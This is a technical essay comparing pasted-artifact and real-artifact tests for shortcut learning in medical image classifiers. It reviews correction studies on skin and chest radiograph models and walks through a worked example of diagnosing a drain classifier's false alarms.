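| Network | Suppression | Poisoned set | Real carriers | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
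| ResNet18 | None | 50.1% | 80.4% | 83.3% |
| | Uniform | 45.1% | 80.4% | 61.0% |
| | If linked diagnosis predicted | 59.5% | 80.4% | 83.3% |
| | If artifact detected | 46.2% | 82.1% | 83.0% |
| | If both | 50.3% | 80.4% | 83.0% |
| VGG16 | None | 20.1% | 78.6% | 79.5% |
| | Uniform | 56.8% | 76.8% | 63.8% |
| | If linked diagnosis predicted | 47.7% | 78.6% | 78.2% |
| | If artifact detected | 27.6% | 82.1% | 79.2% |
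| | If both | 27.4% | 83.9% | 79.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | None | 57.9% | 83.9% | 85.3% |
| | Uniform | 51.7% | 60.7% | 51.5% |
| | If linked diagnosis predicted | 65.7% | 58.9% | 78.6% |
| | If artifact detected | 59.8% | 60.7% | 83.5% |
| | If both | 63.0% | 58.9% | 84.4% |

For all three networks, the version that does best on the poisoned set differs from the one that does best on the real carriers. For VGG16, uniform suppression does best on the poisoned set, but it comes last on real carriers and loses 16 points on clean images. For EfficientNet-B0, suppression when the network predicts a linked diagnosis does best on the poisoned set, but the uncorrected network does best on real carriers by 23 points or more. ResNet18 is the only network for which relying on the poisoned set to choose a version would have done no harm.

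Across all pairs of versions of the same network, leaving out ties, the two tests rank the same version higher in 4 pairs and different versions in 17. But the carrier percentages are all consistent with a group of 56 images, so many of these differences amount to one or two images. This is too little evidence to conclude that the rankings are opposed, though they show no sign of agreement. The drop for EfficientNet-B0, from 47 correctly classified carriers to 33 or 34, is too large to be chance.

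Bareeva and colleagues discuss the poisoned and real settings separately and do not compare the two rankings.

### When one diagnosis fits every image

Some of these accuracies are misleadingly high. The paper also reports the F1 score, which combines, for a single diagnosis, the share of cases the classifier finds and the share of its positive calls that are correct. On the poisoned set, EfficientNet-B0 with uniform suppression has an accuracy of 51.7% but an F1 score of only 8.5%.

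A network that gave every image the same diagnosis would be expected to produce those numbers. If 51.7% of images have that diagnosis, its F1 score is 2 × 0.517 / 1.517, or 68%. The other seven diagnoses score zero, so the average F1 score over all eight is 8.5%. The results on real carriers, 60.7% and an F1 score of 18.9%, fit the same explanation if the carriers include four diagnoses.

The winning score of 56.8% for VGG16 is only five points higher than the score from always naming the most common diagnosis. By F1 score on the poisoned set, suppression when the network predicts a linked diagnosis beats uniform suppression for VGG16 too, by 32.1% to 24.3%. For EfficientNet-B0, no correction improves on the uncorrected network's F1 score of 57.1%.

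### Missing clean images or unrealistic reflections

One possible reason for the disagreement is that a poisoned set contains no clean images. Bareeva and colleagues use this to explain why uniform suppression succeeded with VGG16, since suppressing the artifact in every image may help when every image contains it.

The table gives a rough estimate of how common reflections must be for uniform suppression to help. Compared with no correction, it gains VGG16 36.7 points on poisoned images and loses 15.7 on clean ones, so it is a net gain only if more than 30% of images have a reflection. It beats suppressing only when a linked diagnosis is predicted if more than 61% do. If the test set was a tenth of the archive, the 56 real carriers of all three artifacts made up about 2% of the test set.

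That would make uniform suppression a bad choice for a clinic, but it doesn't explain why the correction gains 37 points on the poisoned set and loses one image among the real carriers, because neither group contains clean images.

Another possible reason is that a pasted reflection differs from a real one. The researchers' check of their artifact directions offers some evidence. They estimated each direction twice, once from pairs of images with and without a pasted artifact, and once from real carriers and clean images. They then used cosine similarity (1 means the same direction, 0 means no relation) to compare each estimate with the change in activations that pasting causes.

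For reflections in VGG16, the pasted pairs scored 0.92 and the real images 0.89, so this network seems to respond similarly to pasted and real reflections. In EfficientNet-B0, the scores for reflections were 0.66 and 0.33, and the estimate from real images scored −0.08 for band-aids. Either that network responds differently to pasted and real artifacts, or real images with the artifact differ from clean images in other ways.

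Unrealistic pasting is therefore not a convincing explanation for VGG16, and the difference in diagnoses seems a more likely one. Because the natural artifacts correlate strongly with particular diagnoses, most real carriers are probably aligned images, on which the shortcut helps. The uncorrected VGG16 is almost as accurate on these carriers as on clean images, so a correction has little lost accuracy to recover. Pasting a reflection onto images of every diagnosis creates many conflicting images, and accuracy falls to 20.1%.

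Scoring the poisoned images separately for each diagnosis would test this explanation. Poisoned images of benign keratosis would be aligned, like most real images with reflections, so the two sets of images should give similar results.

The comparison has two other weaknesses. The carriers include all three artifacts, but the poisoned set has only reflections. The researchers also built the corrections and the poisoned set with the same pasting method, which may have favoured the corrections on that set.

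### Artifacts cropped from real images

*Reveal to Revise* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023), by some of the same researchers, cut artifacts out of randomly chosen real images that contained them and pasted them into test images. The skin artifact was again a band-aid. The study also used hand radiographs, from which a network estimates a child's age. Radiologists place a lead "L" beside the hand to mark the side of the body. All hands in the dataset are scaled to a similar size, so the letter looks larger beside a younger child's hand, and the network can use its size to estimate age.

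They compared four corrections. Two retrain the network with a penalty for relying on the artifact's pixels. One of these uses gradients, which measure how much small changes in each pixel affect the output, and the other uses an estimate of how much the artifact's pixels contribute to the output. The third adds the artifact direction to every training image's activations, so that the direction no longer helps the network. The fourth is uniform suppression. The table shows the most accurate correction on each test set, with the uncorrected network's accuracy in brackets.

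| Artifact and network | Best on the poisoned set | Best on the original set |
|---|---|---|
| Band-aid, VGG-16 | Gradient penalty, 74.4% (71.5%) | Uniform suppression, 80.3% (80.1%) |
| Band-aid, ResNet-18 | Contribution penalty, 77.5% (76.8%) | Gradient penalty, 83.4% (83.3%) |
| Band-aid, EfficientNet-B0 | Uniform suppression, 80.4% (80.1%) | Uniform suppression, 85.5% (85.4%) |
| "L", VGG-16 | Gradient penalty, 65.7% (62.2%) | Contribution penalty and uniform suppression, 78.7% (78.6%) |
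| "L", ResNet-18 | Added direction, 74.4% (66.6%) | Added direction and uniform suppression, 76.1% (75.9%) |
| "L", EfficientNet-B0 | Gradient penalty, 74.3% (73.6%) | Gradient penalty, 78.0% (78.1%) |

The same correction ranks first or ties for first on both sets in three of the six cases. Accuracy on the original set is nearly the same with the best correction as with none, so that set is more useful for checking whether a correction does harm. In four cases, choosing by the poisoned set would have changed accuracy on the original set by at most 0.2 points. In the other two, VGG-16 and ResNet-18 with band-aids, it would have lowered accuracy by about 2 points.

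None of these scores shows whether a corrected network does better on unedited photographs with a band-aid. The original set is the whole test set of about 2,500 skin images, and the paper gives no separate score for the images with band-aids. If there were 50 such images, five more mistakes on them would lower overall accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, which would be easy to miss. The researchers had already developed a way to find these images, so scoring them separately would have taken little extra work.

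Pahde and colleagues warn that a pasted artifact may cover part of the lesion. Some of the 8.6 points that the uncorrected VGG-16 loses on the band-aid set may come from hidden lesions, and no correction could recover those points.

Uniform suppression barely lowered the original band-aid scores here, unlike in the later study. The later study suppressed three artifacts at once, always at the last convolutional layer, whereas this one suppressed a single artifact and chose the layer by validation. The harm to clean images therefore probably depends on how developers apply the method.

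### Trap sets and images from elsewhere

Trap sets use only real images, so they avoid pasting. In Bissoto and colleagues' adjustable version from 2022, a setting between 0 and 1 gives the probability that the trap procedure assigns an image to the training or test set, rather than the image being assigned at random. At 0.5, the correlation between rulers and malignancy is 0.246 in training and −0.074 at test. At 1, this reversal in correlation is much stronger.

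Even at 1, however, the procedure doesn't reverse every artifact's correlation with the diagnosis. Gel bubbles have nearly the same weak correlation in both sets, and patches correlate with "benign" in both. A low score on a trap set therefore can't be attributed to a particular artifact.

The original trap sets from 2020 were hard for every network. An Inceptionv4 network had an AUROC of 0.53 on them, compared with 0.86 for the same design on ordinary splits of the skin images. Bissoto and colleagues tried two ways to improve a smaller network, ResNet18. One replaced everything outside the lesion with the average training image. The other, called Learning Not to Learn, trains extra output layers to detect the artifacts and uses their training signal in reverse, so that the network's features carry less information about the artifacts. The table gives the AUROC on the trap test and on the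 difficult teaching cases in Atlas.

| ResNet18 | Trap test | Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.447 | 0.722 |
| Background erased | 0.624 | 0.705 |
| Learning Not to Learn | 0.514 | 0.760 |

Erasing the background did best on the trap test but worst on Atlas. Learning Not to Learn did best on Atlas, although it raised the trap-test AUROC only to about chance.

The 2022 study recovered more. It sorted the training images into more than 90 groups by diagnosis and combination of artifacts, and trained the network to reduce the loss on whichever group had the highest loss. This method, called GroupDRO, raised the AUROC on the strongest trap test from 0.58 to 0.68. Replacing the background of the test images with random noise and enlarging the lesion raised it further, to 0.74.

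The same edit raised the ordinarily trained network's score from 0.58 to over 0.72. This is in effect a removal test on real images on which the network had done poorly, though the study doesn't present it as one. The result supports the idea that something in the background caused most of the failure, but it can't show that the annotated artifacts were responsible, because the edit also removes the surrounding skin and any clue to the lesion's size.

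On four outside collections, the combination of GroupDRO and edited test images consistently helped only on PAD-UFES-20, a set of smartphone photographs, and did worse on the other three. GroupDRO alone improved results on PH2, a small dermoscopy collection, at every level of training bias. The gains came mostly where the outside images had artifacts like those in training. So in both studies, the method that scored best on the trap test was a poor choice for most of the other real images.

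### Real ink and pasted rulers

*Skin Deep Unlearning* tested corrections on one real artifact, ink, and one pasted artifact, rulers. The ink test used the 130 lesions that Winkler and colleagues had photographed before and after marking the skin. For the ruler test, the researchers superimposed rulers on the unmarked photographs.

To create a strong shortcut, they removed benign images with ink from the training data and added 20 altered copies of each malignant image with ink. They skewed a second training set similarly for rulers. They then compared Learning Not to Learn with Turning a Blind Eye and a hybrid of the two. Turning a Blind Eye trains the network until a detector does no better than chance at telling whether the artifact is present. The table gives the average AUROC over six training runs.

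| Method | Plain (ink training) | Real ink | Plain (ruler training) | Pasted ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.990 | 0.902 | 0.999 | 0.831 |
| Learning Not to Learn | 0.991 | 0.957 | 0.997 | 0.874 |
| Turning a Blind Eye | 0.998 | 0.917 | 0.992 | 0.938 |
| Hybrid | 0.998 | 0.949 | 0.999 | 0.958 |

All three corrections help with both artifacts, but Learning Not to Learn is the best on real ink and the worst on pasted rulers. Its lead over the hybrid on ink is within the variation between runs, but its lead over Turning a Blind Eye on ink and its deficit on rulers are both larger than that variation.

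The reversal could come from the artifacts themselves or from the difference between photographed and pasted ones, because the study varied both at once. Pasting ink onto the plain photographs and testing the same four classifiers would separate the two explanations.

The plain photographs are a weak check for harm, since every classifier scores almost perfectly on them. Another experiment in the paper used unskewed training data and harder test images from elsewhere, and unlearning rulers did not seem to hurt a larger network on ordinary images. After unlearning rulers with the hybrid method, this network scored within 0.01 of its uncorrected version on three test sets and higher on two. The paper's summary table shows bigger gains, but the uncorrected scores there match those of a different network.

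### Recent correction studies

Later papers still tend to study real and inserted artifacts separately. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) adds noise or squares to skin images and chest radiographs. These marks are linked to the diagnosis in the training data and balanced in the test data. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) studies a natural confounder in chest radiographs and, in eye scans, a synthetic one made with a ring-shaped frequency filter.

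*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) comes closer because it covers both natural artifacts, such as pacemakers, and an inserted timestamp. But it reports accuracy on a poisoned test set only for the inserted artifacts. None of these studies tests the same corrected classifier on both real and pasted versions of one artifact.

### What makes a ranking worth trusting

Conflicting rankings are also common outside medicine. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared published results on benchmarks that rank correction methods by accuracy on the group where each classifier does worst. The best method on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures with misleading backgrounds, was second-worst on NICO++, another image benchmark. The methods' scores on the two benchmarks were negatively correlated.

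They propose three requirements for a valid benchmark. An ordinary classifier must do clearly worse on some groups than on others, and different correction methods must get different scores. The benchmark's ranking of methods must also agree closely with the rankings from similar benchmarks, and less closely with those from dissimilar ones.

To decide which benchmarks are similar, they measure how much harder the spurious correlation makes the task:

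*K* = log [*P*(labels | images, reweighted classifier) / *P*(labels | images, ordinary classifier)]

Both probabilities refer to the worst-performing test group. The reweighted classifier is trained with more weight on images from small groups, which makes it less likely to use the correlation. A high *K* means that reweighting helps a lot. *K* is 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++, so the two datasets seem to measure different things, which makes their disagreement less surprising.

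Bell and colleagues advise developers to calculate *K* for their own data and use the method that does best on the benchmark with the closest value. In their trial, this gave the best or joint best result of three selection rules on five of eight datasets, though the gains were mostly small. For the chest radiographs in CheXpert, the closest benchmark was a version of Waterbirds with city and countryside backgrounds. The method that did best on that benchmark had a worst-group accuracy of 74.0% on CheXpert, compared with 71.8% for the method with the best average over all benchmarks and 75.1% for the best method on CheXpert itself. Bird pictures with swapped backgrounds were therefore fairly useful for choosing a method for radiographs, although this test did not involve drains or pacemakers.

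The 56 real images with the artifact in Bareeva and colleagues' study are a poor benchmark for VGG16 and ResNet18 by the first two requirements. The uncorrected networks do nearly as well on them as on clean images, and the five versions of ResNet18 differ by at most one image. The poisoned set meets both requirements better. Uncorrected VGG16 falls to 20.1% on it, and the corrected versions range from 27.4% to 56.8%. The strongest trap test, which uses real images, also separates the methods clearly, with AUROCs from 0.58 to 0.74.

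## What a disagreement says about each test

In the correction studies, the version of a classifier that did best on pasted artifacts was often not the one that did best on real artifacts, and the published figures rarely showed why. The two results for a classifier can combine in four ways, each with several possible causes. A developer who has both results can often tell those causes apart with one more measurement.

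### A large editing effect without a natural gap

Suppose pasting rulers into images raises a classifier's false-alarm rate by 15 percentage points, but the classifier makes no more errors on real images with rulers than on those without.

| Possible explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| The edit leaves flaws | A sham edit adds nearly as many errors as the ruler |
| The pasted ruler is bolder than real ones | The effect shrinks with copies of real rulers at their usual size and contrast |
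| Errors cancel across diagnoses | Benign and malignant images show gaps in opposite directions |
| Real moles with rulers are easier | After ruler removal, these moles have a lower error rate than moles photographed without a ruler |
| There are too few real images | The interval around the natural gap includes 15 points |

The last row is worth checking first because checking it takes only arithmetic. For example, a natural gap of 0 ± 16 points is consistent with an effect of 15 points.

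Many inpainting programs compress and rebuild the whole image, which slightly changes every pixel, including those far from the edit. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) restored the original pixels outside the edited region, and the accuracy of 14 detectors of AI-edited images fell towards chance. The detectors had been responding to the changed background, and a diagnostic classifier might do the same. Restoring the original background is an easy precaution in any editing test.

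Written instructions don't reliably confine an edit either. *Evaluating the Clinical Impact of Generative Inpainting on Bone Age Estimation* (2025) instructed a generator to change only regions without diagnostic value, but the generator still introduced fused growth plates, which skewed the predicted ages.

To look for such flaws, one can train a small network to tell edited images from originals, as *Med-Banana* (2025) does with 100 images of each kind, half of them for training. For a ruler test, the edited images should be shams, because otherwise the network could succeed by spotting the ruler. If the network can tell shams from originals, the edits leave traces that a diagnostic classifier could also use. If it can't, 100 training images may have been too few.

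The effect can also be genuine but too small to cause errors, especially if the editing test measures scores. *ICON decomposition* describes a similar case, though without edits, in a network that estimates age from brain scans. The network's predictions depended slightly on how often people drank alcohol, even after accounting for age and several other variables. But its average error on a test set with unusual drinking frequencies differed by only about 0.03 years from its average error on a matched control set.

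### A natural gap without an editing effect

The opposite result may mean that the edit failed, though people often blame case mix. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) tested three image editors on everyday pictures and used a vision-language model to check whether each edit had worked. For one set of background changes, the model accepted 92.5% of the edits, but only 53% of the accepted images had the new background. No editor succeeded in adding or removing watermarks more than 9% of the time. If a classifier's score didn't change on those pictures, that would be almost no evidence about whether it uses watermarks.

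Failed edits are less common with better editors, and Afaq and Raza report that 94.7% of insertions and 92.3% of removals were valid with the latest version of their method, though these edits changed signs of disease, not drains. If removal has a larger effect in the edited images where an independent detector finds no artifact, incomplete removal explains at least part of the disagreement.

The main alternative explanation is that some cases are harder. *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* explains that critically ill patients can usually be X-rayed only while lying on their backs, which makes a pneumothorax harder to detect. It also cites a study in which an AI system did worse on these supine radiographs than on upright ones. If patients with drains are more often X-rayed lying down, their position may explain some of the gap, and the gap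 should shrink when researchers compare only supine images.

The classifier may also be using a monitor cable or other equipment beside the drain. If so, the gap should shrink among images with similar equipment, and painting out the cables should change the predictions.

An insertion test may use an unrepresentative template, such as a short, pale ruler when most real ones are long and dark. Pasting in a range of real rulers would reveal this.

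Finally, the artifact may hide the lesion. If thick ink covers the border of a mole, inpainting replaces the ink with generated skin and can't restore the border. The model's errors remain, so the removal test shows no effect even though the ink caused them. These errors should occur mostly in images where the ink overlaps the lesion. Covering the same part of unmarked lesions with plain skin should cause similar errors.

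### Effects in opposite directions

Pasted rulers can raise a classifier's overall error rate while real rulers lower it, even if both affect its scores in the same way. Suppose a ruler, pasted or real, raises the error rate by 10 percentage points on benign lesions and lowers it by 10 points on malignant ones. In an edited test set with 80% benign lesions, the overall error rate rises by 6 points. If only 30% of the real images with rulers show benign lesions, rulers lower the overall error rate on those images by 4 points. The two tests agree when errors are counted separately for each diagnosis.

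The two sets may also contain different forms of the artifact. Images with one manufacturer's scale bar might come mostly from a cancer clinic, and images with another's from a screening programme. A classifier could then learn to associate the first bar with malignancy and the second with harmless moles. Sorting the real images by type of bar and pasting each type separately would show whether it had.

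If the directions still differ within one diagnosis and one form of the artifact, case mix becomes the likeliest explanation.

### Agreement for the wrong reason

Even when both tests show that an artifact causes errors, the classifier may not have learned a shortcut. The artifact may hide part of the lesion, as a bandage can whether it is real or pasted. It may also be unfamiliar, as large dark corners were to the classifier trained without them.

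A drain can also cause false alarms because it resembles the edge of a collapsed lung, which appears as a thin line. *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* lists chest tubes and skin folds among the linear features that AI systems mistake for a pneumothorax. A classifier could make this mistake even if drains were equally common with and without pneumothorax in its training data.

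Small effects on both tests can also be misleading. Nauta and colleagues suggest that a classifier might rely more on colour patches when they appear beside difficult lesions. If a clinic starts using patches on more ambiguous lesions, both results could change without any change to the classifier.

### Checking the edit

A sham edit should match the real edit in everything except the artifact. For a drain, a researcher can move the drain's outline to a part of the chest without a drain, inpaint that area with the same settings, and count how many of the model's decisions change. The random ellipses in the colour-patch study work on the same principle, but this sham edit matches the drain's shape and size.

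If a generator redraws the whole image, the equivalent sham edit is to rebuild the image without requesting a change. *PRISM* (2025), which presents a text-guided editor for medical images, reports that rebuilding barely changed a classifier's outputs. But the editor struggled with small text, so it would be a poor choice for testing hospital tags. A sham edit with no effect rules out a general reaction to editing, but not a reaction to faults the edit introduces at the artifact.

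Removing the artifact and then reinserting it can expose some of these faults. The researcher paints out a real drain and pastes a drain from another patient along the same path, because pasting the patient's own drain back would just recreate the original image. If removal lowers the score and reinsertion raises it, damage from the inpainting is unlikely to explain the drop, because most of that damage is still there. If the score stays low, either the pasted drain is a poor copy or the inpainting damage lowered the score. This check can't help if removal didn't change the score, because the original drain may still be partly visible.

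To test whether a template is too bold or too faint, researchers can cut the artifact out of many real images and paste each copy at its original size, contrast and position. They should report the range of effects as well as the average, since a few large rulers may cause most of the errors. Using many copies rules out dependence on a single template, but some copies may not fit their new images. For instance, a drain from a large patient may follow an impossible path through a smaller chest.

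### Matching the real images

For the real-image test, researchers can compare images that have the artifact with images that lack it but match in diagnosis, severity and source. They should also report how many images had no match.

Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, assembled images that make much of this possible for drains. Their test images are all supine radiographs from one hospital, and the researchers recorded the width of each pneumothorax. The table covers patients with a pneumothorax on one side.

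| Width of the pneumothorax | With a drain | Without a drain | Share with a drain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 cm | 203 | 69 | 75% |
| 1 to 2 cm | 162 | 46 | 78% |
| Over 2 cm | 142 | 55 | 72% |

One of the classifiers had an AUROC of 0.767 for pneumothorax with a drain and only 0.601 without. Size can explain little of this difference because drains are about equally common at every width here, and position and hospital can't explain it either. This makes a drain shortcut considerably more plausible than the earlier comparisons of NIH images did. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* reports a similar result for CheXNet, a widely used radiograph classifier, which did poorly on pneumothorax without drains in every size group and improved as the share of patients with drains rose.

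Rueckel and colleagues mention other catheters and other illnesses as possible hidden cues, which matching would not control for unless someone had recorded them. They also warn that a patient with a drain may have a small remaining pneumothorax that isn't visible on the radiograph, so some negative labels may be wrong.

### Control classifiers and staged images

A control classifier shows how much of the effect comes from a learned link between artifact and diagnosis. The developer trains the same network again on images that either contain no artifacts or contain them equally often with each diagnosis, so that the artifact gives no clue to the diagnosis. The developer then repeats the editing test on this control.

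Training both kinds helps. If only the artifact-free control reacts strongly to a drain, the drain is probably causing errors because it is unfamiliar. If both react strongly, the drain may resemble the disease or hide something. If only the original classifier reacts strongly, that suggests it uses the drain as a shortcut.

*ICON decomposition* used a balanced control for a network that identified binge drinkers from brain scans with 60.0% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy fell to 53.3% when the network was retrained on a subsample in which sex was unrelated to drinking. Sex therefore probably supplied most of the original signal, although the smaller training set could also have lowered accuracy.

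A network trained as a control can learn a new shortcut. Nauta and colleagues used inpainting to remove colour patches from their training images. Only benign images had contained patches, so the new network could have learned to associate traces of inpainting with benign lesions, as they acknowledge. They found little sign of this, and suggest adding random inpainting to the training images if it occurs.

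Staged before-and-after images, like those in the ink study, rule out editing flaws and case mix. Doctors wouldn't insert a chest drain just to test a classifier, but many patients have radiographs from shortly before and shortly after a drain is removed. The lung may change between the two, so a radiologist would have to select pairs in which it looks the same. Even then, the pairs wouldn't show whether the classifier had learned a shortcut or whether the result would hold for other patients.

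### A drain classifier, step by step

The numbers in this example are invented. A pneumothorax classifier raises false alarms on 30% of 400 radiographs that show a drain but no pneumothorax (120 images), and on 12% of 2,000 radiographs that show neither. The natural gap is 18 points, with a 95% interval of about ±5. After an inpainting program removes the drains from the 400 radiographs, the false-alarm rate is 28%, an effect of only 2 points.

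The developer first checks whether the drains are gone, because the check is quick and the 2-point effect would be meaningless if the edits had failed. A separate drain detector still finds a drain in 240 of the 400 edited images. The number of false alarms is unchanged in those images but falls from 48 to 40 in the other 160, which lowers their false-alarm rate by 5 points. These 160 may have had unusually short or faint drains, so the developer asks a radiologist to outline every drain and repeats the removal on all 400 images. The false-alarm rate falls to 24%, an effect of 6 points.

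A sham edit, with the same outlines moved to the other side of the chest, raises the false-alarm rate by 1 point, so the corrected effect of the drains is 7 points. Pasting other patients' drains into the edited images brings the rate back to 29%, close to the original 30%. Inpainting damage is therefore unlikely to explain the result.

That leaves 11 points that visible drains don't explain. The developer reweights the drain-free images to match the mix of hospitals and patient positions among the images with drains. This raises the false-alarm rate on the drain-free images from 12% to 19%, which accounts for 7 of the 11 points. Matching on monitor cables and other tubes as well raises it to 22%, which accounts for another 3.

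Patients with cables may just be harder to classify, so the developer also paints out the cables and other tubes. In the images whose drains were already removed, this lowers the false-alarm rate by 3 points after correcting for the effect of a sham edit. The classifier does seem to respond to this equipment.

The developer's last and most resource-intensive check is to train a control model on data in which drains are equally common with and without pneumothorax. Removing drains from the images lowers the control's false-alarm rate by 2 percentage points, compared with 7 for the original model. About 5 of the 7 points therefore come from the learned link between drains and pneumothorax. The other 2 may come from the drain's resemblance to the edge of a lung.

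| Source of the natural gap | Points | Check that identified it |
|---|---|---|
| Learned link between drains and pneumothorax | 5 | Control classifier |
| Appearance of the drain | 2 | Control classifier |
| Hospital and patient position | 7 | Matching |
| Cables and other tubes | 3 | Matching, then removal |
| Unexplained | 1 | |

With 400 images, each of these numbers could easily be wrong by 3 points, so the one unexplained point is within the margin of error. The split between position and cables also depends on which the developer matches first, because patients lying in intensive care tend to have more equipment. But the main finding is fairly secure. The original removal test missed most of the drains' effect, and even a perfect removal test would have explained less than half the gap.

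### Which test should have the last word

One position is that the test on real images should take precedence, because errors on real images affect patients. In the example, a patient with a drain and no pneumothorax has a 30% chance of a false alarm, whether the cause is the drain, a cable or the patient's position. In a real case, one of Rueckel and colleagues' classifiers could not distinguish patients with an untreated pneumothorax from patients who had a drain but no pneumothorax. A ward with many such patients shouldn't use it, whatever the reason for the failure. A hospital can also run this test on a finished product without the manufacturer's help.

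The opposing position is that only an intervention can show what a classifier uses, since case mix can also produce a gap, as Weng and colleagues warn. A developer who saw only the 18-point gap might spend months balancing drains in the training data and reduce the gap by just 5 points. The gap can also change when hospitals change whom they treat or how they position patients, even if the classifier does not.

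Each position is right about a different decision. A hospital deciding whether to clear a classifier for use needs the classifier's error rates on real images like the hospital's own. It should look at these rates separately for each diagnosis and allow for the uncertainty in small groups. The natural gap alone isn't enough, since a classifier that is wrong on 40% of images with drains and 40% of images without them has a gap of zero. An editing test can't override a bad result on real images. But if there are no real images of some combination, such as melanomas with colour patches, a large effect in an editing test is a good reason to withhold clearance until someone collects them.

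Repairing a classifier requires knowing what to change, so edited-image tests should guide the repair, but they aren't always necessary. Rueckel and colleagues trained a second classifier with outlines of the pneumothorax in every positive image. Its AUROC differed by 0.06 between cases with and without drains, compared with 0.17 for the first classifier. The researchers suggest that outlines could also reduce reliance on cues nobody has identified. The second classifier also had different training images, so the outlines may explain only part of the improvement. A developer would still need real images to confirm that any repair worked.

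Sometimes the easiest remedy is to change how clinicians take the pictures. After the staged ink experiment, *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* recommended avoiding skin markings in images meant for a classifier. That advice makes sense whether the classifier learned ink as a shortcut or makes errors on inked images for another reason. Clinicians can't keep drains out of images in the same way. Perfectly repairing the shortcut in the example's drain classifier would lower its false alarm rate only from 30% to about 25%, so a hospital with a 20% limit would still have to reject it.
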